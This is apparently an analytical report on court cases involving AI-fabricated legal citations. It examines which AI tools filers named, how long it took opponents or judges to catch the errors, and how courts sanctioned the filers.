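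Another large firm, Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, admitted in October 2025 that one of its lawyers had lied to a bankruptcy court in Alabama by denying that generative AI had played a part in filings with fabricated citations. The firm repaid more than $55,000 in legal fees to the law firms that had complained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gordon Rees Admits AI Misuse in Hospital Bankruptcy, Repays Fees* (2025). In December a federal magistrate judge criticised the firm's citations in a different case because several did not support the propositions beside them. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes a further accusation by an opponent in February 2026, which isn't enough on its own to meet Charlotin's inclusion rule.

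In a similar British case, *Cork v Smith* (2026), a junior associate at Pinsent Masons, a large London firm, submitted false material from an AI tool that the firm was piloting. When the judge queried a citation, the associate replied with an explanation that was also AI-generated and inaccurate. The lawyers in charge of the case didn't know that the associate had used AI. Unusually, the judge could read the chat transcript, which contained repeated reminders from the tool to check citations against authoritative sources, according to Joanna Goodman in the Law Society Gazette. Such reminders are easy to add, but the associate in this case ignored all of them.

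### The missing tool field

The AI tool is unknown for most entries. Vaquill found that 321 of the 587 US lawyer entries in October 2026 had "Implied" in the tool field and 145 had "Unidentified". Only 117, or 20%, named a product.

In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Charlotin told Burton that "Implied" means the court suspects AI use but no party has confessed to it. Burton recoded 342 US entries from June 2023 to October 2025, including those by pro se litigants, and found that 195 fit this description. In another 89, the filer had admitted using AI but had not identified the tool. For Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), Jukka Ruohonen, a researcher based in Denmark, examined all 719 entries then in the database and also found that most named no model.

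The table compares the tools that Pfefferkorn identified in her 114 lawyer cases with Vaquill's count a year later, which should include nearly all of her cases. Some lawyers used more than one tool, so some cases appear in more than one row.

| Tool | October 2025 (34 cases name one) | October 2026 (117 entries name one) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | about 57 |
| Claude | 5 | 14 |
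| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 6 |
| Google Gemini | 3 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 3 |
| Products sold to lawyers | up to 11 | 30 to 40 |

ChatGPT's share of the cases with a named tool has stayed at about half. The last row is less exact because it depends on what counts as a legal product. For 2025 it combines Pfefferkorn's figures for Westlaw (6), Lexis (3), CoCounsel (1) and Archie, an assistant from the legal software company Smokeball (1). She counted Ghostwriter Legal, an app for lawyers that runs on ChatGPT, under ChatGPT. Goodman notes that Harvey, a well-known legal AI product, also started out on OpenAI's models. Counts by brand therefore don't show how often each underlying model was used.

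The same brand name can also refer to different models over time. "ChatGPT" in the *Mata* entry means a 2023 chatbot that couldn't search for anything, but in a 2026 entry it could mean a much stronger model with web access. Few entries are as specific as *Lepp v. Mallett*, from January 2026, in which a Michigan plaintiff without a lawyer had given the court a "Legal Analysis Report" produced with ChatGPT-4o.

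#### Who names a tool, and why

When a court record names the AI tool, it is usually because the filer admitted using it. Sullivan & Cromwell admitted using AI without saying which product, and the Gordon Rees lawyer at first denied using any. A court can often infer from an invented case that a lawyer used AI, but it can't easily tell which chatbot, because the invented cases look much the same.

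Lawyers also have more reason to name some products than others. Someone who relied on an expensive tool from a legal publisher can present the error as a reasonable mistake. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that one lawyer told a court he had trusted Lexis+ AI because of its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". He was still fined $3,500. A lawyer who pasted a question into a free chatbot lacks that excuse and might prefer to say only "AI". This would inflate the count for legal products relative to the count for chatbots, though nobody has measured by how much.

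Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name specific legal products. The share of cases with a named tool fell from 30% in Pfefferkorn's sample to 20% in Vaquill's count, but the number of lawyer entries grew about fivefold, so there could still be many more accusations against vendors.

Even a named tool may not have caused the error. The K&L Gates brief involved three products, and a simple count includes each of them. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the lawyer listed the research services Casetext and vLex among her sources, and the court never found out which of them, if any, had produced the false material. Grammarly, a writing assistant, also appears in the data. Ruohonen takes this as a sign that proofreading with AI carries risks, but a lawyer who used Grammarly may also have used another tool.

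### *United States v. Farris*

The evidence about which AI tool was used is unusually good in one recent case. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges in Kentucky and was appealing the longer sentence he had received for playing a leading role. The trial court had appointed Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience and a clean disciplinary record, to represent him at public expense. Howe filed the main appeal brief on 21 October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026).

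The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe had cited. One was attributed to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the others to two of the court's own earlier decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, which made a mix-up between sources unlikely.

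The brief also misstated what the two decisions held. It said the court had reversed a longer sentence in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court did rule for the defendant, but on a narrow point about how to count the participants in a crime. Howe's brief quoted the decision as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although he had conceded that he did.

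On 23 February 2026 the court ordered Howe to explain who had written the briefs and how he had checked them. He answered that a member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to it in the same file. He did the same for the reply brief, which repeated two of the false quotations. His office had bought CoCounsel the previous August, and he told the court he wasn't familiar with it. He accepted that the AI had generated the false quotations and that he had not verified them properly.

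The cited authorities were all real, as one would expect from a tool that retrieves decisions before it writes, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the errors. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit wrote that citing real cases did not absolve Howe, and that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

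The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs over.

*Farris* is strong evidence that a legal publisher's product can produce false quotations and that an experienced lawyer can miss them. But the court identified the product partly by luck. If Howe had renamed the file and admitted only to using "AI", the entry would probably read "Unidentified".

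### Why the most-named tool can be the safest

Readers can't rank these products by risk from the counts because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with each one. This would be true even if courts caught the same share of the errors from each product.

| Product | Filings written with it | Filings with errors that a court rules on | Errors per 1,000 filings | Rulings that name the product |
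|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 120,000 | 240 | 2 | 60 |
| Legal product B | 10,000 | 60 | 6 | 30 |
| Legal product C | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, Chatbot A is the safest of the three products per filing, but lawyers name it more often than the other two combined, only because they use it so much more. The gap would be even wider if they disclosed every product at the same rate, since they name the chatbot a quarter of the time and the legal products half of the time.

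If lawyers had instead written 44,000 filings with each product and the rulings were unchanged, Chatbot A would have about 5.5 errors per 1,000 filings, B about 1.4 and C about 0.5, reversing the ranking. The last column, the only one a reader of the database can see, would stay the same.

The real figures have this problem, and they also include 466 US lawyer entries marked "Implied" or "Unidentified", four times as many as those that name a tool. If a tenth of these 466 involved a legal product, the true number of legal-product entries would be more than double the 30 to 40 that Vaquill found.

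It would help if the companies published usage figures by type of task. Researchers can also put the same legal questions to several tools, as Varun Magesh and colleagues did in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Because the number of questions is known, they can calculate an error rate for each tool, but that rate includes errors a lawyer might catch before filing.

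## Who caught the errors and how long it took

Charlotin's database has no field for who caught an error or when. A researcher has to read the court's order to find out who noticed a false citation, and usually also needs the docket, the court's list of everything filed in a case, to find out when.

Some of the database's free-text summaries identify who caught the errors. For *Fora Financial v. Teona Ostrov Public Relations*, a New York case from January 2025, Charlotin quotes the court's complaint about citations leading to "different or non-existent cases". But these remarks have no standard format, so counting them requires reading every row.

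No published study seems to have coded who caught the errors, or how fast, for the whole database or a random sample of it, though several came close. Pfefferkorn credits the discoveries in her 114 lawyer cases to "opposing counsel and/or the court's own investigation" without separating the two. Warren (2025), in *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings*, reports a Westlaw search for rulings from July 2025 that returned 22 cases in which "courts or opposing parties" had found non-existent authorities, also without separating them. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases from the database, but studied what the lawyers did after the discovery.

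*GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a report from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, draws on 520 cases from ten jurisdictions. The Centre tried to record when each filer had used AI, which would usually be shortly before the filing, but left these dates out of the report because they often can't be determined from the case record alone.

The remaining evidence is impressionistic. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that opposing lawyers often point out the fake cases and that judges sometimes find them first. This is probably right, but "often" could mean 55% or 90%. Someone could work out the figure for the American federal courts, where the public can read most filings online for a per-page fee. It would be much harder in Australia, where court filings may not be public, as the UNSW researchers note.

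### Three intervals

The time from filing to ruling consists of the detection lag, which ends with the first flag on the record, and the time from that flag to the ruling. In *Mata*, the detection lag was 14 days and the ruling came 99 days later, for a total of 113 days.

The database dates only the ruling, so it is easy to confuse the detection lag, from filing to flag, with the time from flag to ruling. A reader might wrongly conclude that the fake cases in *Mata* went unnoticed for nearly four months. The time from flag to ruling depends mostly on hearings, deadlines and how long the filer keeps making excuses. The detection lag is the part that matters for safety, because a judge could rely on the false citation during that time without any warning.

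The detection lag can overstate how long it took to discover an error, because an opponent may warn the filer privately weeks before the court hears of it. In the English case *Ayinde*, in which a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases, the housing authority's solicitor raised the problem and threatened to seek costs, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI*.

The ten cases below illustrate each way an error has come to light. They are not a representative sample, so the average time taken to catch the errors would not be meaningful. Dashes mark dates that would have to be looked up in the docket.

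| Case | False material filed or issued | First flag on record | Detection lag | Who raised it | Ruling or correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | 1 March 2023 | 15 March 2023 | 14 days | Opponent | 22 June 2023 |
| Prince Global bankruptcy (Sullivan & Cromwell) | 9 April 2026 | By 18 April 2026 | At most 9 days | Lawyers for other parties | — |
| *Jakes v. Youngblood* | 5 May 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 22 days | Opponent | — |
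| *United States v. Farris* | 21 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 | 125 days | Court | 2026 |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | — | — | — | Court | September 2025 |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | — | — | — | Court, with both sides at fault | June 2026 |
| Delaware federal case | 2025 | — | — | Court | November 2026 |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* | — | On appeal | — | Nobody at trial | June 2025 |
| Judge Neals's opinion | 30 June 2025 | 22 July 2025 | 22 days | Losing side's lawyers | 23 July 2025 |
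| Judge Wingate's restraining order | 20 July 2025 | 22 July 2025 | 2 days | State defendants | 22 October 2026 |

### When the opponent notices

Opponents have a motive to find errors in a motion, and they usually have a few weeks to answer it. A good answer requires reading the cases the motion cites. That deadline is probably a large part of why the lags at the top of the table are short.

In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a Pennsylvania case, the defendant's lawyer cited a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a point about defamation claims that the decision doesn't make. The plaintiff responded 22 days later. Liu and colleagues cite the first page of that response as an example of how the work of checking shifts to people who didn't write the brief.

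Opponents also catch errors made by people who have no lawyer. In a Manchester civil case, a person representing themselves produced four authorities with ChatGPT's help. One was invented, and the other three were real cases with made-up quotations. The other side's lawyer looked more closely and found that the quoted paragraphs didn't exist, according to an article on the University of Salford's website. This is probably the unnamed Manchester case in Charlotin's database.

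Being caught once doesn't always stop a filer. In the New York mortgage case *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, the bank's lawyers noticed that the borrower's opening appeal brief cited six non-existent cases. His lawyer then cited more in later filings, bringing the total to 23, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* (2026). A case like this has several detection lags, one for each filing. The later ones should be shorter, because by then the opponent knows to check everything. Researchers who recorded only one lag per case would have to decide which filing to count from.

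How well this route works depends on the opponent. Avianca's lawyers were helped by knowing aviation law, but recognising fake cases that way may be getting harder, because an unfamiliar name is less suspicious if briefs regularly cite obscure decisions. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks and looked at how well known the cited cases were. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmarks, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For GPT-4o models, the median fell as low as 105.

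An opponent without a lawyer is even less able to catch a fabricated citation. Liu and colleagues point out that people representing themselves lack access to the commercial legal databases and that the free ones have gaps, so failing to find a case is weak evidence that it is fake. A lawyer's false citation may therefore go unchallenged longer against such a person than against a law firm. Nobody has measured this, though researchers could do so using court dockets.

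Lawyers used to assume that the cases cited by the other side at least existed. Barago (2026) argues in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* that they no longer can, and uses the Sullivan & Cromwell letter as her example. After that case, the law firm's name on a brief isn't much of a guide to which citations need checking.

### When only the court notices

Opposing lawyers miss many fabricated citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court found fake citations in two briefs and fined the lawyer who filed them $10,000. The opposing lawyers learned of the problem from the court's order to show cause, according to the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. The court refused to award them legal fees or costs because they had neither detected the fake citations nor reported them. According to the legal website Xira, the ruling raises the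 new question of whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fabrications.

*Landberg v. City of New York* suggests how competent lawyers miss such errors. The plaintiff, who had tripped on a loose brick in a pavement, sued the landowner and the city, lost, and appealed. While preparing for the hearing, the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in her lawyer's brief and ten more citations that misrepresented the law. Neither defendant had mentioned them. The city's lawyer explained that she had read the brief but focused on the part about the city. Two defendants normally split work this way, but it leaves gaps when each relies on the other. One judge wasn't persuaded and told counsel that a lawyer doing the work "would have to notice".

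The lower court had already ruled for both defendants without a trial, and the appeals court upheld that ruling. A side with a strong case may answer a bad argument without looking up the authorities it cites. That could explain some of the silence, though this is a guess about motives.

Judges know their own court's decisions, which helps them catch false statements about those decisions but not about other courts' rulings. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the federal appeals court in Chicago found that about half of the cases in a brief either didn't exist or were falsely attributed to that same court. The judges asked the government's lawyer whether his side should have noticed. *Farris* and the Israeli case *Vechtel* also involved false quotations from the court's or the judge's own earlier decisions.

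Errors take longer to surface when judges have to catch them, because judges and their clerks usually read the authorities long after the opponent's reply was due. In *Farris*, 125 days passed before the court raised the problem. Checking for errors also takes judges away from other cases. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo in Laredo, Texas, wrote in July 2025 that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI errors. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, decided the same month, the court told the parties to be more diligent about flagging them.

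In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an age discrimination case, the court likewise criticised the opposing lawyers for staying silent. The problem began with one memorandum. According to NYSBA, the junior lawyer who drafted it had written at least ten filings containing hallucinations.

#### When both sides fail to check

The arrangement assumes that at least one side reads the sources. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in June 2026, both sides submitted false citations. *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* (Amir, 2026) reports that the judge removed lawyers after learning that both sides had used AI to argue. If each side asks a chatbot to answer the other's brief, the exchange can continue without either lawyer opening a law report. The false citations may even seem more credible as a result, because an opponent who argues with a case seems to accept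 that it exists.

In the Australian criminal case *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*, the defence gave the Supreme Court of Victoria submissions containing non-existent cases and made-up quotations from a report and a parliamentary speech. It then filed a revised version that also contained AI errors. According to UNSW researchers, neither side had checked the material before it reached the judge.

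The judge in *Withers* called the situation unusual, and it probably was in June 2026, at least among cases that courts had noticed. It will probably become more common as more lawyers on both sides draft with AI, and it is also the hardest pattern for an outsider to find.

#### Long gaps and a signed order

The date of a ruling reveals little about when the errors were found. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found in November 2026 that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief from the previous year, after the court discovered AI-generated authorities in it. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them and spared the third, a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. At least ten months passed between the brief and the ruling. The court might have found the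 authorities within a week and spent the rest of the time on the sanctions, or the authorities might have gone unnoticed for most of a year. The docket would show which happened.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, no one in the trial court caught that an order relied on fake cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, and the judge signed it, refusing the wife's request to set aside the divorce. American trial judges often sign orders written by the winning side, which saves time but means that an invented case can pass directly from a lawyer's draft into a court's ruling.

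The husband's brief on appeal then cited more non-existent cases. Judge Watkins of the Georgia Court of Appeals wrote that the court could "only speculate" that AI had produced them, according to Ars Technica's article *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. The court sent the case back to the trial judge, partly because the fake cases made it impossible to review the wife's request properly.

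An appeal is a poor way to catch this kind of error because it comes late and happens only if the losing side can afford it and thinks it worthwhile. If the wife had not appealed, the order would have stood, and no later ruling would have recorded what was wrong with it.

### When the false material is the judge's own

Two federal judges issued rulings in the summer of 2025 that contained errors from their staff's use of AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later questioned both judges about the errors.

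Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, refused on 30 June to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion attributed invented quotations to real decisions and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to him about the errors on 22 July, and he withdrew the opinion the next day. That October, he told the administrative office of the federal courts in a letter that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission.

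Judge Henry Wingate's case, in Mississippi, took much longer. A group of teachers, students and organisations had challenged House Bill 1193, a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July 2025 Wingate temporarily blocked the law. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that appear nowhere in the law, and relied on declarations from four people who "may not even exist".

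The state's lawyers flagged the problems two days later. They were well placed to spot them quickly, since they knew who was suing the state and could check its statute. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July, and removed the original from the public docket. He refused the state's request to restore the original and called the errors clerical.

The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a supposed Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month, but it stayed in the order. The appeals judges addressed the problem at oral argument the following year, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). One judge asked whether the panel could be confident that invented citations hadn't affected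 the result, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

The Fifth Circuit ruled on 22 October 2026, 459 days after the order. It vacated the preliminary injunction that Wingate had later issued against the law, and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion described the proceedings as "a botch job, to say the least". One judge joined it in full, and the third joined only the final paragraph, which ordered the reassignment and sent the case back.

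#### What the opinion establishes about AI

The evidence that AI played a part comes from Wingate's October 2025 letter answering Grassley's questions, which covers only the July order. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting" aid, and that an early draft had reached the docket by mistake without his chambers' usual review.

According to Robinson, Smith's opinion relies on that explanation for how the errors arose. Smith also writes that the court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had manipulated the governing law, which reads more like sarcasm than a finding about software. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* summarises the ruling as blaming the judge's careless use of AI tools for the fabrications. That is fair for the first order, but the panel also faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent, and his account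 doesn't connect those misreadings to Perplexity. A researcher coding this case should record AI use as admitted for the first draft and unknown for the rest.

Judges also control the record in a way that lawyers don't. Smith wrote that the court was "grateful" and "lucky" to have the original order, which it had only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. Without that exhibit, an outsider reading the docket would have found a backdated, mostly corrected order and little sign of what it replaced.

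### Why the observed lags are too short

The table records lags only for errors that somebody caught. A false citation from 2025 that nobody notices until 2028 can't be included in an average calculated today. The errors that will take longest to find are therefore still missing, which lowers the observed average.

Suppose that filers submit 100 briefs with false citations at the start of every month. Someone catches 50 of each batch after one month, 30 after six months and 20 after two years. The true average lag is always 7.1 months, but a researcher who looks only at the errors caught so far would calculate a shorter one.

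| Time until someone catches the error | Briefs per month | Caught by the end of year 1 | Caught by the end of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 6 months | 30 | 210 | 930 |
| 24 months | 20 | 0 | 260 |
| All | 100 | 810 | 2,990 |
| Average lag | 7.1 months | 2.3 months | 4.6 months |

At the end of the first year, the average time to catch an error appears to be 2.3 months, less than a third of the true figure, because none of the slow cases has surfaced yet. Two years later, the average has doubled to 4.6 months. A researcher might report that courts and opponents were getting worse at spotting fake cases, although their checking had not changed.

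Growth makes the bias worse. Most of the real entries are recent. If the number of false filings has grown about as fast as the number of entries, most false filings are too recent to have been caught after a long lag.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that someone eventually catches every error. If nobody ever caught the slow 20, the observed average would settle at about 2.9 months, no matter how long one waited. The database adds further delay because it requires a ruling as well as a flag. Anyone working from final rulings could not have calculated a lag for the Delaware brief until November 2026, however early the court noticed the problem.

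Statisticians can often adjust for unfinished cases if they know how many there are, as when a medical study tracks patients who haven't yet fallen ill. But nobody has a list of the false citations that remain unnoticed. A modest alternative is to group cases by filing date, wait a year after each group, and compare only the lags under a year. This omits errors caught later, but it does so for every group, so changes in the lags under a year would still be informative. Researchers could also learn from audits of a lawyer's older filings after a first false citation is exposed. The court in *Billups* ordered the firm to conduct such an audit and report the results.

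### Do misrepresented cases survive longer?

Subtler errors may be harder to catch, because a simple lookup exposes only invented citations. Liu and colleagues stress that different errors need different checks. Software also struggles more with the subtler errors.

Wingate's order allows a similar small comparison, though between other kinds of error. Within two days, the state's lawyers flagged the wrong parties and the misquoted statute, which they could check from memory or their own files. The invented Fourth Circuit case, which someone had to look up, was still there after the correction. The amount of work needed to check an error seems to affect how quickly someone catches it.

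The few dated cases, however, don't show a clear difference in how quickly opponents caught invented cases and misrepresented real ones. The plaintiff in *Jakes* responded to a misrepresented authority after 22 days, and CorMedix's lawyers took the same time to respond to an opinion full of false quotations and misstated outcomes. Avianca's lawyers took 14 days to respond to invented cases. An opponent who reads every authority to answer a brief will find both kinds of error in the same reading. The 125 days in *Farris*, where all the authorities were real, may reflect slower detection, or may reflect the slower timetable of a court that checks for itself.

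A bigger obstacle is that misrepresentation can go unrecorded even when somebody notices it. An opponent who sees that a decision doesn't support the brief may just argue that the other side misread it. If the judge agrees and rules on the point without mentioning AI, the database has nothing to include. An invented case is much harder to treat as an ordinary disagreement.

Invented cases also help people find misrepresented ones. The judges in *Landberg* found three apparently fictitious cases and ten misrepresentations, and the *Mata* brief also contained both kinds of error. When a careful reader can't find a cited case, they stop trusting the rest of the brief, but a brief that cites only real cases gives no such warning. Misrepresented authority may therefore be more common than Demir's figure of 42% of database matters suggests. Some of the misrepresentations in those matters probably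 came to light only because the same brief cited an invented case.

A researcher could test this with the dockets by comparing detection lags for entries coded only as "Misrepresented" with those for entries that include an invented case, separating errors caught by opponents from those caught by courts. This matters because research tools that retrieve real decisions should shift the errors towards misrepresentation. If those errors do take longer to catch, a fall in new entries could partly mean that the remaining mistakes have become harder to spot.

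## How courts punished the filers, and whether it deterred others

A judge who finds a false citation can respond with anything from a warning to ending the case. In September 2024, a federal court in Hawaii warned the pro se litigant in *Martin v. Hawai* and required a declaration with further submissions, according to Charlotin's entry. A public reprimand also carries no fine, though it can hurt a lawyer's career. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court in North Carolina found that a government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, had knowingly filed a brief with fabricated quotations. The court wrote that this would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but it issued only a reprimand because he had already suffered professional consequences.

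Courts that fine lawyers order them to pay either the court or the opposing side. The lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* had to pay the Fifth Circuit $2,500. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the lawyers to pay the other side $8,044.25, the cost of about 23 hours of work, mostly spent answering their bad brief.

Courts also use penalties other than fines. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a table of 19 American matters, reports that a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn* in July 2025, reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar, but did not fine them. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal judge in Oregon permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

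Bar authorities can also discipline lawyers, usually later. California's bar court suspended a lawyer named Ardestani for one year over a single filing but put all except the first 30 days on hold, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*.

### How often filers pay

Most filers pay nothing. Langham counted the outcomes of the American entries in Charlotin's database on 27 July 2026. The percentages and monthly averages below follow from her counts.

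| US entries | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 524 | 668 |
| Pro se litigants | 308 (58.8%) | 405 (60.6%) |
| Lawyers | 208 (39.7%) | 256 (38.3%) |
| Money sanctions | 97 (18.5%) | 58 (8.7%) |
| Referrals for discipline | 59 (11.3%) | 21 (3.1%) |
| Entries per month | 44 | 98 |
| Money sanctions per month | 8.1 | 8.5 |

The most common range was $1,000 to $5,000, which accounted for 37 of the 97 monetary sanctions for 2025 and 26 of the 58 for 2026. Ten of the 2025 sanctions were under $100.

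Lawyers pay more often than the overall shares suggest. In October 2026, Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 entries for US lawyers (27%) listed a sum above $1. These sums, which include fee awards, had a median of $3,000, and 69 of them were $5,000 or more.

### The claim of a crackdown

Langham's counts don't support her description of them as an "ongoing crackdown" or her claim that courts are giving fewer warnings. Courts imposed about as many money sanctions per month in 2026 as in 2025, while the number of entries per month more than doubled. Referrals for discipline fell from about five a month to three.

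ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) makes a similar claim based on dollar amounts. It puts American penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more, but about $109,700 in Oregon and $30,000 in the Sixth Circuit make up 96% of that sum. Its February total of $250 also omits the $2,500 fine in *Fletcher*. A quarterly total this dependent on two orders is weak evidence of what happens to an ordinary filer.

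Some orders have been very harsh. Two federal courts in Alabama each issued one on 31 March 2026, according to the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, the court suspended a lawyer from practising in the district for three months and ordered him and his firm to pay more than $47,000 in fees. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, the court ordered payment of more than $55,000 and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Still, Langham counted four penalties above $50,000 in 2025 and two in the first seven months of 2026, which isn't a rise either.

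#### Why the share fell

The mix of filers explains almost none of the fall in the rate of money sanctions. Pro se litigants seem to pay less often than lawyers, so a growing share of them would lower the average, but their share rose by less than two percentage points. The assumption most favorable to this explanation is that every money sanction in 2025 fell on a lawyer, which would mean 97 of 208 lawyers paid, or 47%. At that rate, the 256 lawyer entries for 2026 would have produced about 119 money sanctions, or 17.9% of all entries, but there were only 58.

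Delay probably explains more, because judges often decide that a filer must pay and set the amount months later. In *Couvrette*, 101 days passed between the two orders. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later, in October 2026, ordered him to pay nearly $39,000. For entries from 2025, judges have had more time to issue such orders and Charlotin has had more time to add them.

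To match the 2025 share, though, another 66 of the 2026 entries would have to end in payment, which is 11% of the 2026 entries that have no payment so far. In the January 2026 copy of the database, four of the 50 newest entries (8%) were orders to show cause, and the newest entries should have the highest share of pending cases. Even if 8% of the 2026 entries were still pending and all of them ended in payment, the 2026 share would reach only about 17%.

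So some of the fall is probably real. Judges may have become more lenient, perhaps because fake citations no longer shock them. Charlotin and his tipsters may also have got better at finding routine orders that mention a fake case only briefly, which would lower the share even if judges behaved the same. Someone could separate the effect of delay from these other causes by comparing rulings' outcomes at the same age, for instance exactly one year after each ruling.

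### Oregon's price list

The Oregon Court of Appeals has tried to make its fines predictable. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, decided on 3 December 2025, it fined a lawyer $500 per false citation and $1,000 per false quotation or misstatement of the law. The brief cited two invented cases and attributed one invented statement of law to a real case, so the lawyer owed $2,000.

The judges looked at penalties elsewhere, which ran from $1,000 to $10,000 in the examples they cited, and considered the amounts they had set reasonable for a first offence. The lawyer had apologised but not clearly explained what happened, so the judges saw "little reason to think that the conduct will not recur" without a sanction. They let the clients file a new brief, but if the same lawyer wrote it, he had to certify that he had drafted it without generative AI and had read every source.

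A penalty per error is easy to calculate, but it matches the harm poorly. A filer pays $500 for an invented case, whether it is cited on the point that decides the appeal or in a string of background citations, and twice that for a single false quotation.

The court soon imposed a smaller fine than its own rates called for. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, the lawyer William Ghiorso had filed a brief with at least 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations, which would have brought a fine of at least $16,500 at those rates. In March 2026, the court capped the fine at $10,000, citing his detailed explanation, his new office procedures, and the fact that he had responded before *Ringo* came out. But Law & Crime reports that opposing lawyers had told Ghiorso about the fakes in April 2025, and that he did nothing about them for seven months.

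In *Williams*, a month later, the court awarded fees to the opponent instead of using the set fines. Six of the nine cases cited in the opening brief had false quotations or did not plausibly support the points they were cited for, so the opponent would have to respond again to a new brief. A fine paid to the court would not have covered the opponent's cost of doing so.

### *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*

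The largest American monetary sanction in the database comes from a family dispute over a winery, in which Joanne Couvrette, as trustee of her mother's estate, sued two of her brothers. Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was from California and had permission to appear in this one case. Timothy Murphy, an Oregon lawyer, was local counsel, and the court's rules require local counsel to "meaningfully participate". Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the two sanctions orders.

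Couvrette's side cited two non-existent cases in January 2025 and seven more on 4 April. That same day, the brothers' lawyers pointed out the first two and suggested that AI had hallucinated them. Four weeks later, Couvrette's side filed another brief with six more fake cases. In late May, it filed amended briefs that left out the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported. Judge Mark Clarke wrote that Brigandi had "attempted a coverup" instead of correcting the errors.

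Clarke's order of 12 December used the penalties that the state court had set nine days earlier, which came to $15,500 for fifteen invented cases and eight invented quotations. He worried that fixed penalties might not deter lawyers, who "weigh risks and rewards for a living" and might decide that the time saved on research was worth the risk. So he added the brothers' legal fees for dealing with the false filings. In March 2026 he set these fees at $94,704.38, which brought the total to $110,204.38. He ordered Brigandi to pay 85% of the fees and Murphy, who hadn't reviewed most of the briefing, to pay 15%.

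The opponents' legal bill therefore makes up 86% of this record penalty. The next-largest American sum, $85,567.75 in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, also consists of legal fees. Such awards depend on how long the dispute lasted and what the other side's lawyers charge, so they are a poor measure of how badly a filer behaved.

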